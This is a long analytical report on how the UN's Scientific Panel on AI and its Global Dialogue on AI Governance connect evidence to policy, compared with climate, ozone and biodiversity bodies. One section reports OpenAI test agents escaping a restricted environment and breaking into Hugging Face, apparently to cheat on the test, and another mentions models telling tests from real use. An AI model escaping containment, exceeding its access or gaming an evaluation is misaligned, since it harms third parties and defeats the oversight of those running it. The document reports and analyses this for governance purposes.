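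Requests to other bodies may be the most underrated kind. On the second day, a working group of UN agencies presented a survey that counted 623 initiatives to build AI capacity, of which only 87 involved more than one UN entity. The group had done part of this work because governments, in an earlier UN agreement on the information society, asked it to map capacity-building, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. The Dialogue could use its own texts to make similar requests, for instance that agencies merge overlapping training programmes.

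The EJIL: Talk! post predicts that access to AI technology will be the theme most likely to yield commitments. This is plausible because richer states can offer money, training or computing power without changing their own laws. But the details were missing in July. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres would be set up by the next Dialogue, and that she could not yet give any figures.

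### Is it only talk?

In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) describes "polite consensus on the surface" in Geneva and deep disagreement beneath it about what AI governance is for. He contrasts this with the early internet, whose builders disagreed about much but shared the aim of letting all networks connect. He also complains that the United States and China were present but reluctant to take on collective commitments. He quotes Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, who thinks the Dialogue and the AI summits have produced few lasting mechanisms for collective action.

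The comparison with the internet is a little unfair to the Dialogue. Networks had an immediate reason to adopt the common standard, because any network that rejected it lost its connection to the others, while a government loses almost nothing by ignoring a shared definition of an AI incident. This makes the Dialogue's weak results easier to excuse, but it also makes Komaitis's pessimism more reasonable, since governments have to cooperate out of goodwill rather than self-interest.

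Defenders of the Dialogue argue that meetings can influence behaviour before any law exists. At a Global Network Initiative event in Geneva, the moderator said that norms, standards and gatherings such as the Dialogue can provide direction "while regulation follows". The best evidence came from Japan's representative in the safety session, who said that Japan had based both its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD's non-binding AI principles. France added that 56 companies had signed up to the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, which are also voluntary.

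These examples show that soft agreements can lead to law and to company promises. However, both began with a text that governments had agreed on, in groups much smaller and more alike than the UN, and the Dialogue has no such text yet. Talk also shapes norms better when people return to the same question and can see whose position has changed. Finlay suggested that each Dialogue should measure progress against a shared baseline. Because the Co-Chairs and possibly the topics change every year, the second pair would have to decide to keep some questions from Geneva to make that comparison possible.

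It is fair to describe the first session's results as "only talk", but that is not yet a good reason to give up on the process, because the first meeting had to establish who would come and what they would discuss. The criticism will be much stronger if the second Dialogue also ends with four statements that nobody opposes.

### Common understandings

Williams and Cha, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, have 199 days between their appointment and the opening in New York to get governments to agree on common understandings on priority areas. Their predecessors had 248 days, by Tammsaar's count, and did not have to negotiate anything. Governments could perhaps finish over the summer, since the review of the Global Digital Compact is not until September 2027, but most stakeholders would already have left.

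The mandate is loose enough that very different texts would satisfy it. On child protection, for example, governments could agree on any of these:

1. Protecting children from AI-related harms is a priority area.
2. Developers should test chatbots for risks to children before release.
3. By 2029, each government will report on how it checks that developers do this.

The first kind of statement would technically meet the mandate but add almost nothing to the Co-Chairs' summary except the governments' consent. The second would give developers and regulators something to act on, and the third would let people find out whether they had acted. A useful result would include at least one or two statements of the second kind. Child protection is a promising subject for these, and Tammsaar said governments might put aside their ideological and political differences on this issue.

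Consensus risks weakening every sentence of the text. The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees this as the central tension of the process, because including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to agree on anything substantial. A smaller group of governments could address this by promising more alongside the common text. Baerbock recommended something similar in Geneva, saying that progress at the UN had always needed alliances across regions and that countries did not have to wait for all 193 members.

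The order of work also matters. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), published by NYU's Center on International Cooperation before the first session, proposed a step-by-step roadmap. For incident reporting, governments could first agree on a definition of an incident, then on a reporting form, and then on who must file it. Agreeing on a definition requires little of them and would still be useful if they never agreed on who must file.

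### What stakeholders lose

There is a good case for letting governments alone agree on the common understandings, with stakeholders only contributing. Governments have to carry out what they agree, and voters can remove many of them. Before the Geneva meeting, Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Hindustan Times, in *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*, that elected governments set public priorities while companies and civil society advise on the trade-offs. It would also be odd to give Microsoft or Google, whose executives were on the list for Geneva, a veto over rules for their own products.

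The change could still affect what the text contains. A negotiation without the groups that put safety first is likely to emphasise capacity more. The text may also lose specific proposals. In the safety session, Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, asked governments to set up a working group on content authenticity before the New York meeting, with a clear role for civil society. The Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue could report such an idea even if only one organisation had raised it, but a negotiated text will include it only if a government adopts it.

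Stakeholders would also no longer see who objected to what. In Geneva they heard governments state their positions and could answer in the same session. Civil society groups later gave their own account of the discussions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, including points they thought the Co-Chairs' summary should recognise. They cannot write such an account of talks they do not attend. Large companies would suffer least because they can afford staff to visit diplomats in New York, whereas members of a small group from a country with few AI experts may not even get visas.

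Williams and Cha could reduce these losses without giving stakeholders a vote. They could publish each draft, allow two or three weeks for written comments, and explain which proposals they passed on to governments. Business groups and civil society organisations commented on published drafts of the founding resolution in 2025, so the UN would not have to invent a new procedure.

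## How findings reach the Dialogue and questions return to the Panel

The Panel is guaranteed a place at every Dialogue, where it presents its annual report. Questions from the Dialogue are much less certain to reach the Panel. The General Assembly required some links between the two bodies, permitted others and left the rest to the people who run them.

| Channel | Direction | Status in the founding resolution | Use in 2026 |
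|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the annual report | Panel to Dialogue | Required at every session | One hour in Geneva on 6 July |
| Exchange with the General Assembly | Both ways, but only with states | Required, up to twice a year | 19 June |
| Thematic briefs | Panel to anyone who reads them | Permitted | First brief on 21 September |
| Consultation of outside experts | Experts to Panel | Permitted, informally | Panel considers a regular mechanism |
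| Panel members in thematic sessions | Both ways | Not mentioned | Dialogue's Co-Chairs explore the idea before Geneva |
| Contact between the two pairs of Co-Chairs | Both ways | Not mentioned | Talks about the Geneva programme |

Even the required channels are limited. The Assembly set a maximum of "up to twice a year" but no minimum. In a draft of the Geneva programme from UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, the report gets one hour, which starts with the Panel's Co-Chairs, followed by brief reflections from other Panel members, governments and stakeholders. That leaves very little time for anyone to question a finding and hear a reply.

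The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue no express power to commission work from the Panel. Governments in the ozone and climate treaties can ask expert bodies for particular reports, but participants in the Dialogue can only make suggestions, which the Panel may or may not take up. Nobody has to respond to the Panel's findings either, even to explain why they reject them. That includes its findings on inequalities, which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called "impossible to set aside" when the report came out, according to the United Nations.

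The Assembly could commission work itself by passing another resolution, and the Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. A company or a civil-society group would first have to persuade a government to propose one. Findings can also have a modest effect without going through the Dialogue, because the founding resolution encourages UN agencies to consider the Panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity. An agency could redesign a training course in response to a finding without waiting for governments to discuss it.

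### The first exchange with the General Assembly

The Panel's Co-Chairs met the Assembly for almost three hours on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Thirty countries spoke individually, four groups of countries made joint statements, and the Holy See spoke as an observer. The report would not be published for another 12 days, so the speakers could comment on its outline but not its findings.

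Delegates wanted incompatible things from the Panel. The Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the Philippines suggested recommendations designed for developing countries. India endorsed the group's statement but warned the Panel against prescribing policy. Switzerland also said political recommendations were not the Panel's job. Bengio agreed with India and Switzerland, as his mandate requires.

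The demand for recommendations is understandable, because a ministry with many AI specialists can work out how to act on a neutral finding, while a ministry with none may not know where to start. The ban on prescribing policy is therefore harder on poorer countries than on rich ones, although it protects the Panel's standing with all of them.

The EU suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, labour markets, children and the environment. Ressa replied with the Panel's own ideas, which overlapped with the EU's on children and the environment. She said the Panel had already discussed them, so the overlap does not show that the EU influenced the choice.

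The exchange was more useful for learning how the Panel operates. When the EU asked about disagreements, Bengio described a procedure that the report does not explain. Each member could read the finished text and either sign off or record a dissent at the end of the report. No single member could block publication, and nobody recorded a dissent.

Other questions went unanswered that morning. The UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and the Group of 77 and China asked how its work would feed into UN negotiations. Annalena Baerbock, who chaired the meeting, invited the Co-Chairs to answer in writing. If the Panel publishes its written answers, governments that did not ask and stakeholders who had no right to speak can use them too.

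### Two findings on their way through Geneva

The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems remain underdeveloped, and that about 75% of the computing power for AI is in the United States and 15% in China. These two findings show what can happen to evidence once it enters the Dialogue.

| Stage | Control of autonomous systems | Concentration of computing power |
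|---|---|---|
| Report, 1 July | Reliable methods remain underdeveloped | 75% in the United States, 15% in China |
| Plenary, 6 July | Guterres wants common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them | Bengio says commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the direction and speed of AI |
| Safety session, 7 July | Speakers propose independent evaluation and compatible incident reports | Bogantes Zamora warns that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence |
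| Co-Chairs' summary, 8 September | Absent from the four areas of convergence | "Persistent divides" in computing power, among other things |

By the time the finding about control reached the safety session, it had softened into a point about checking systems. When the report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua. At the session, Finlay told participants that Guterres's call for common baselines and verification had stood out for her the day before (UN Transcripts).

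Developers use control methods to stop an AI agent from doing something harmful, and inspectors use verification methods to find out whether those controls work. If no reliable control method exists, a shared inspection regime will mostly confirm that, or inspectors will settle for checking something easier. Common tests could still help researchers develop better controls, so the proposal is a sensible response to the finding, but it makes the problem sound closer to being solved than the Panel thinks it is.

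By September, control no longer appeared in the most prominent part of the record, the four areas of convergence as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them. Few governments may have raised the subject, those that did may have disagreed, or López and Tammsaar may have thought it too technical for a short list. The omission alone does not show which explanation is right, or that anyone rejected the finding.

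The finding about computing power did stay on the list, and according to CADE, the Co-Chairs noted calls for more investment in it. But its meaning changed. The Panel's figures show who has computing power, while the four areas describe a shortage among those who lack it and do not mention the two countries that hold 90% of the total.

More investment would ease the shortage of computing power but might not reduce its concentration. By the Panel's figures, the 191 UN member states other than the United States and China share about 10% of the world's AI computing power. To reach 20%, they would need 2.25 times their current capacity, even if the United States and China stopped building. If those two countries doubled their capacity, the others would need 4.5 times their current capacity. A laboratory in Nairobi would still benefit from a new computer, but Bogantes Zamora's worry about who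 produces the evidence would remain.

Governments had put capacity-building first in their submissions, so findings may survive when they match what governments already want, but two findings are too few to establish that. The comparison also slightly favours computing power, because it was a natural subject for the Dialogue's separate session on AI divides.

### Five days to read, 300 days to wait

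The Panel published its report on a Wednesday, and the Dialogue opened the following Monday. Delegations had two full working days and a weekend to read it, consult experts at home and change their speeches. A minister's speech often has to pass through several offices, so many governments had probably decided what to say before they saw the findings.

The Republic of Korea and Pakistan had anticipated this problem in the June exchange. Korea asked the Panel to share the report before the Dialogue, and Pakistan wanted early information about its scope (UN Transcripts). Korea's UN ambassador, Jihoon Cha, is now one of the two people responsible for the second Dialogue, so he is well placed to press for an earlier date.

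About 300 days separate the first Dialogue from the second. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach 2.7 to 5.5 times its starting level in that time. Delegates in New York will therefore be discussing noticeably different systems from those in Geneva.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report "will inform" the Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027. That implies publication before the meeting, but the Panel's page gives no date. If the report again came out five days before the Dialogue, as in 2026, it would appear on 28 April. This would be worse than in 2026, because governments also have to negotiate common understandings on priority areas. If they finished by May, as the timetable requires, they would have written most of the text without the report.

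Earlier publication would, however, leave the Dialogue with older evidence. Suppose the Panel stops taking in new evidence at the end of January, spends six weeks on outside review and translation, and publishes in mid-March. Governments would then have about seven weeks to use the report. But its newest evidence would be three months old when the Dialogue opened, and at the faster doubling rate, agents could by then complete tasks almost 70% longer than in January. This gap seems acceptable, because most findings would still hold after three months, and the Panel could add a two-page update in late April.

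### The attack on Hugging Face

Four days after the Geneva meeting ended, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents escaped from a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

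The known damage was small. Scientific American reports that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. But the attack mattered for the Panel's evidence on control, which had come partly from laboratory tests. Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: its goal conflicts with what people want, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its environment prevents it from doing so. He said the attack had met all three "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

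Others responded to the attack long before the UN could. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures from two other AI laboratories among the early responses. The Dialogue had no meeting where it could discuss any of this. López and Tammsaar published their summary eight weeks after the attack, but it was meant to record what participants had said in Geneva.

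The Panel responded on 21 September with its first thematic brief. According to Common Dreams, the brief distinguishes between an AI system that makes a mistake and one that competently pursues a goal its user does not want. Better planning skills reduce the first problem but can make the second worse. The Panel also traces the attack to several safeguards failing at once, including the isolation of the test network, the handling of passwords and other credentials, and monitoring.

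The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. People eventually stopped this attack, but the Panel writes that this is no assurance that they can reliably control agents. That reading is reasonable, but one incident is little evidence of how often such incidents happen, and Hindustan Times notes that the test was designed with weak guardrails. The attack is therefore better evidence of what agents can do under poor supervision than of how they behave in ordinary products.

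In July the Panel had not planned a brief on the control of agents, but it was free to add one. The brief took 72 days from the start of the attack, which is slow for a response to a news event but fairly quick for 40 experts who need to agree. Much of the detailed evidence only came out on 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published their investigations, as Fortune reported that month.

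A brief has no guaranteed audience, though. The Panel released this one at a good time, just before national leaders began their annual speeches at the General Assembly. Panel members also spoke at an event that day, but The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* places it on the sidelines of the Assembly. It was not one of the plenary exchanges the founding resolution provides for, where states could put their views on record.

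The event also showed a weakness of informal channels. The brief warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unraveling". Asked about other experts' public warnings of human extinction, Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Both statements can be true, since a danger can be serious without threatening extinction. But a diplomat who heard only the brief's warning would think the Panel was much more concerned than one who heard only Barral's remark.

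Governments can use an annual meeting to discuss the slower questions that an incident raises, but not to manage the emergency itself. By May 2027, researchers may know whether developers changed how they isolate test systems, whether the changes worked and whether similar attacks followed. Governments could then use a case that every delegation knows to discuss a common definition of an AI incident.

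They need not wait until May to start. Williams and Cha must hold consultations among governments on the common understandings, and they could invite Panel members to explain the September brief there. The founding resolution neither provides for such an invitation nor rules it out. Inviting Panel members is probably the fastest way to get new evidence into the Dialogue process before the New York session, although stakeholders might not be present.

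### Who staffs and pays for the two bodies

The Assembly gave neither body its own budget or staff, so both rely on people from across the UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI. Several UN organisations form a joint secretariat for the Dialogue, and their heads joined Guterres on stage in Geneva (United Nations). The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and the UN Innovation Network lists it as the entity behind the Co-Chairs' summary.

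So the same office works with both the Panel, which handles evidence, and the Dialogue, which handles direction. Its staff hear what puzzles governments and know what the Panel is working on, so they could usefully carry questions between the two, much as the water manager and the farm adviser did in Nebraska. But those two answered to people on more than one side, while the UN staff answer to an envoy who promotes policies of his own. If questions pass through his office in private, nobody outside can tell which ones he encouraged or dropped.

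Donors must fund anything beyond this basic support. In the founding resolution, the Assembly specified that voluntary contributions "are made public in the interest of full transparency". The Panel has named four early donors without giving amounts. That may satisfy the wording, but readers cannot tell whether the Panel could survive losing any one donor.

In June, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep funding the Panel's in-person meetings because the one in Madrid had been so productive. Scientists often depend on governments for money, and this does not make their findings unreliable, but it is uncomfortable for a panel to ask for donations in the same meeting at which it hears what governments want from it. A predictable sum from the UN's regular budget would remove much of the discomfort if member states agreed to pay it.

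The Panel is also short of time. Most members attended two or three meetings a week while writing the first report, and Ressa said they had all spent much more time on it than they expected. If a closer link with the Dialogue brings in more questions, the Panel will need more staff or its members will have to drop other work.

### Proposals for a closer link

Joris de Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation in November 2026, argues that the Panel and the Dialogue are most valuable when used together. He recommends that the new Co-Chairs treat the Panel's work as "a trusted scientific compass" when planning their consultations and the second session. For instance, they could build one session around the September brief and ask each speaker to address its findings, which the first Dialogue's broad clusters did not require.

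The proposal needs no new resolution, because the Co-Chairs already choose the topics. It carries little risk to the Panel's independence as long as evidence flows only from the Panel to the Dialogue. The main danger is that governments and companies will lobby Panel members more heavily once a chapter in the report can put a subject on the agenda. The Co-Chairs would also have to keep room for important subjects that depend little on scientific evidence, such as who should pay for computing power in poor countries.

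The Center on International Cooperation's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* makes the bolder proposal of a common framework for testing frontier models, "co-developed with IISP-AI [the Panel] and regulators". The framework would include risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. It would address the gap in control methods far more directly than another discussion could.

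But it would also give the Panel a job that its mandate seems to exclude. A threshold for disclosure depends on how much risk people will accept and how much companies may keep secret, so setting one is a policy decision. The Panel would later have to assess whether a framework it had helped write was working, and would have a reason to judge it favorably. It would be safer for the Panel to report how reliable each test is and for regulators to choose the tests and thresholds.

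The Panel could meet Korea's request for an earlier look at the report with almost no downside. It could send the final text to every delegation two or three weeks before publication, provided that it accepts no changes after that. It should not circulate a draft, because governments would try to negotiate the wording. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents, and sharing only a finished text would respect those limits.

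None of these ideas lets Dialogue participants put questions to the Panel. Early drafts of the founding resolution included a duty to pass on participants' suggestions, which Williams and Cha could revive voluntarily. After the New York session, they could publish a list of perhaps ten questions from governments and stakeholders. The Panel could reply within two months, saying which it would take up and why it had declined the rest.

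This is riskier than de Mooij's proposal, because the choice of question can influence the answer. A government that opposes regulation might ask how much a pause in AI development would reduce economic growth, but not what losses it might prevent. The Panel would therefore need the right to reword questions as well as refuse them. In this case, it could offer to assess both the costs and the benefits of a pause, and the published list would show the original question next to the new one.

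## How climate, ozone, biodiversity and earlier AI assessments connect science to policy

Governments in the ozone treaty can order a report from their expert panels and receive it by their next meeting. The Dialogue cannot do this with the UN Panel. In climate and biodiversity, governments commission the assessments and also approve the summaries line by line. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for a series of government summits, was already assessing AI before the Panel existed.

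| | Who sets the questions | Who writes | Who approves the text | How long it takes | What the policy body must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: IPCC and the UN climate convention | IPCC member governments; the convention can invite a report | Experts, many of them nominated by governments | Governments, line by line for summaries | Six to seven years a cycle | Nothing specific, though its five-yearly stocktake draws on the findings |
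| Ozone: assessment panels and the Montreal Protocol | The treaty's member governments | Scientists and engineers, some from industry | The panels themselves | Four years for a full assessment, often under a year for a specific question | Review its controls at least every four years |
| Biodiversity: IPBES and the UN biodiversity treaty | IPBES member governments, after requests from treaties and others | Experts, many of them nominated by governments | Governments, line by line for summaries | About three years | Nothing specific |
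| AI: Safety Report and summits | Governments set the subject; the chair and writers choose the rest | About 100 experts | The chair and writers | About a year | Nothing |
| AI: UN Panel and Dialogue | The Panel, within its mandate | 40 members, with some help | The members | A year | Hear the report |

The cycle lengths for climate and biodiversity come from Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Giving governments more control over an assessment does not seem to make them more likely to act on it. Under the ozone treaty, governments choose the questions but do not edit the wording of the answers, and they have acted on those answers far more than in the other fields.

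### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), member governments decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected leaders of each working group choose authors from these nominees and from other experts whose publications they know.

Outside experts then review the first draft for at least six weeks, and normally for eight. Governments and experts review the next draft for at least eight weeks. Unless governments shorten them, the two reviews take at least 14 weeks, about as long as the UN Panel had for its entire first report. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses online.

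Governments accept the full report as a balanced account without debating its sentences, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers through what the IPCC (2024) calls "detailed, line-by-line discussion" in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. Delegates see each sentence on a screen and propose changes, which the authors check against the underlying chapters. If delegates cannot agree, a smaller group works on the sentence and brings it back. A government can therefore weaken or remove a sentence, but it should not be able to add a claim that the chapters contradict.

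*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, describes them as the last chance to shape the part of the report that reaches ministers' speeches and the press. Governments use that chance. In April 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had co-led the report's chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject. The chapter itself remained, though few ministers read the full chapters.

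In exchange for such losses, the IPCC gets a summary that every participating government has reviewed and let pass, which should make it harder for any of them to disown the findings later. Four governments tested this in 2018.

### The 1.5°C report

In the December 2015 decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, governments invited the IPCC "to provide a Special Report in 2018" on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would keep to that limit. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, according to CAN South Asia's *IPCC*.

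The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took two and a half years. It had 91 authors from 40 countries and received 42,001 review comments, according to IISD's *IPCC special report limiting global warming to 1.5C will require unprecedented transitions*. In October 2018, more than 500 participants from over 130 countries met in Incheon, in the Republic of Korea, and went through the report's summary in six days. They did much of the work in plenary and discussed harder passages in what Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) calls "informal huddles". As AFP summarised the text they agreed on, keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by nearly half within 12 years.

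Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the convention's scientific advisory body had to agree on one sentence about the report. Almost all of the nearly 200 countries wanted to "welcome" it, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Kuwait and Russia would only "note" it. Supporters replied that governments had commissioned the report themselves, according to Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks*, but after two and a half hours the countries still had not agreed. The advisory body works by consensus, so four countries could block the text, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2018) protested.

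The US State Department said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", according to *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. The United States had agreed to the summary in October, but a US delegate told the meeting that this did not imply endorsing specific findings. That seems to conflict with the IPCC's own account, in which approval is one of the levels of government endorsement. A Saudi negotiator went further and said the report had scientific gaps, although his government had not blocked the summary either.

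Eco-Business' *COP24 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Katowice* reports that, in the conference's final decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion", but not the report itself, and invited countries to use it.

So approval did not bind the governments that gave it. Four countries' refusal to "welcome" the report also mattered less than it seemed to at the time. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, governments recognised the report's best-known figure, that holding warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. They did not promise to make the cut, but the figure became the agreed measure of what the 1.5°C goal requires, and campaigners could use it to criticise any government whose plans fell short.

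### Three years of argument over ten months

Since early 2024, IPCC governments have been unable to agree on when to publish their next three main reports, which cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to limit warming). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, told Reuters that governments usually approve timelines in "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026).

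The date of the new reports matters politically this time because governments will conclude their second global stocktake, a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, at the climate summit COP33 in November 2028. If the new reports are not ready, negotiators would have to rely on those from 2021–22. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

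| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The fastest and slowest options for the mitigation report are only ten months apart. The technical phase of the stocktake, when experts and officials examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under every option only the report on climate science would be out by then. The other two reports could at best inform the political talks that November.

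India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time. They argue that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish research before the cut-off and to take leave for unpaid IPCC work. More than 30 countries, including European, Latin American and small-island states, want the evidence ready for the summit. Some in this group accuse oil producers of stalling. Russia's economy ministry responds that timing the science to suit a negotiation endangers the IPCC's independence.

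Both complaints have some force. The worry about poorer countries' scientists is real, and Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports that Kenya has asked for resources as well as time. Paying authors from poorer countries for their time would address part of that worry without any delay. But governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

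The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session on 16 October. At a virtual meeting in early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a March session in Singapore. Skea had warned that all three reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026. He called the budget deal encouraging, but Vautard called the IPCC's announcement of it "misleading" because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

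Consensus lets a minority of governments delay evidence that they would rather not discuss, or that they think their own scientists had no fair chance to shape. The UN Panel is less exposed to such delays because the General Assembly's founding resolution requires an annual report and governments don't vote on when it is published.

### Ozone: a question, an answer and a binding rule

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three expert panels advise them on ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The treaty requires member governments to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of evidence in these areas. They can also send the panels specific questions between reviews, and no government approves the wording of the replies.

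One such exchange began in New Delhi in autumn 2006, when the member governments asked the technology panel to examine future demand for HCFCs and practical ways to reduce emissions. These chemicals had replaced some of the most harmful substances in refrigerators and air conditioners. They still damage the ozone layer, though less, and are powerful greenhouse gases. Developing countries were using more of them every year and did not have to freeze their use until 2016.

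The panel reported in August 2007. It compared what earlier phase-out dates would do for the ozone layer and the climate, and it examined how far carbon credits were encouraging factories to make more of one common HCFC. In September, governments met in Montreal and brought the limits forward. The table gives the schedule for developing countries.

| Years | Old limit on HCFCs | New limit |
|---|---|---|
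| 2013–2014 | None | 100% of average use in 2009–2010 |
| 2015 | None | 90% |
| 2016–2019 | 100% of use in 2015 | 90% |
| 2020–2024 | 100% | 65% |
| 2025–2029 | 100% | 32.5% |
| 2030–2039 | 100% | 2.5% on average, to service old equipment |
| From 2040 | 0 | 0 |

If a country's baseline is 100 tonnes a year under both schedules, the old rules would have allowed it 2,400 tonnes from 2016 to 2039. The new rules allow 872.5 tonnes, about 64% less. The actual reduction is probably larger, because use was growing and the old rules used a later baseline year.

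The change was an "adjustment", which under the treaty binds every member about six months after official notice, without each country having to ratify it. Adjustments can cover only chemicals already in the treaty. Adding new ones, such as the HFCs that governments brought under control in 2016, requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

The panel's report was only one reason for the deal. Several governments had proposed faster schedules before it came out, and richer countries promised that the treaty's fund would cover the agreed extra costs for poorer ones. But the report gave negotiators a recent technical answer to their own question while they argued about dates. The new limits came less than a year after the question.

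The technology panel also makes recommendations, which the UN Panel may not do. When a country asks for an exemption, for instance to keep using a banned pesticide on a particular crop, a committee under the panel assesses the request and recommends an amount, and the governments then decide. These recommendations cause less trouble than they would in AI because the committee applies a test that the governments wrote. A user qualifies only if no technically and economically feasible alternative exists.

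Many of the people who know whether a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical works are employed by companies that sell the substitute or the product it would replace. The ozone panels have always included some of these people, which creates conflicts of interest. The harm is limited when the question is narrow, because other engineers can check whether a particular foam or inhaler performs as well without the old chemical.

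### Biodiversity: an assessment that governments asked for

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012 and borrows much from the IPCC. Its member governments collect requests from countries, environmental treaties and UN bodies, and decide which to include in the work programme. They also approve each summary line by line. According to Oweke, members of both the IPCC and IPBES set the rules for handling conflicts of interest and preparing reports, whereas the UN Panel had to devise its own.

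In 2016, members commissioned a global assessment. About 145 authors from 50 countries spent three years on it, and governments approved the summary in Paris in May 2019. Its best-known finding is that around one million animal and plant species face extinction. The assessment calculated this figure by taking the share of species at risk in well-studied groups, assuming a lower share for insects, and applying both to an estimated total of about eight million species.

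In December 2022, governments in the UN biodiversity treaty adopted the Kunming-Montreal framework, with 23 targets for 2030, such as conserving 30% of the world's land and sea. The background section of the agreement repeated the figure of one million species facing extinction. Parties to the same treaty had largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s because it answered questions they had not asked. A lot had changed in between, including the state of nature and public concern about it, so governments' request for the later assessment can't be the whole explanation for the different response, but it seems to be part of it.

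The one million figure probably helped as well, because it is easy to quote. It is a rough estimate, but the method behind it is clear.

IPBES has no power over what governments do next. They set their own national targets under the framework, and the treaty has no penalty for missing them. Under the previous plan, governments agreed on 20 global targets for 2020 and fully met none.

### The International AI Safety Report and the summits

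At the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a report on the state of the science, and Bengio agreed to chair it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 96 experts contributed to the full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives 33 contributing countries, perhaps because it counts the three organisations too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published the report and runs its secretariat.

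The nominated advisers comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. This gives governments an early view of the text without the veto they have at the IPCC. The writers also use research that has not been peer reviewed, choosing sources for their originality, their impact and how openly the researchers describe their methods and limitations. Unreviewed work is hard to avoid in AI because important results often appear online long before a journal accepts them, if one ever does, but using it places a lot of trust in the writers.

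The 2026 edition, published on 3 February 2026, concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. The experts found that testing before release had become harder, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The team had also published two short updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow for some findings.

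Each edition arrived just before a summit, and the summits have done little that anyone can trace to it.

| Summit | Time between the report and the summit | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 4 days | 16 companies promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 12 days | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the US and UK do not sign |
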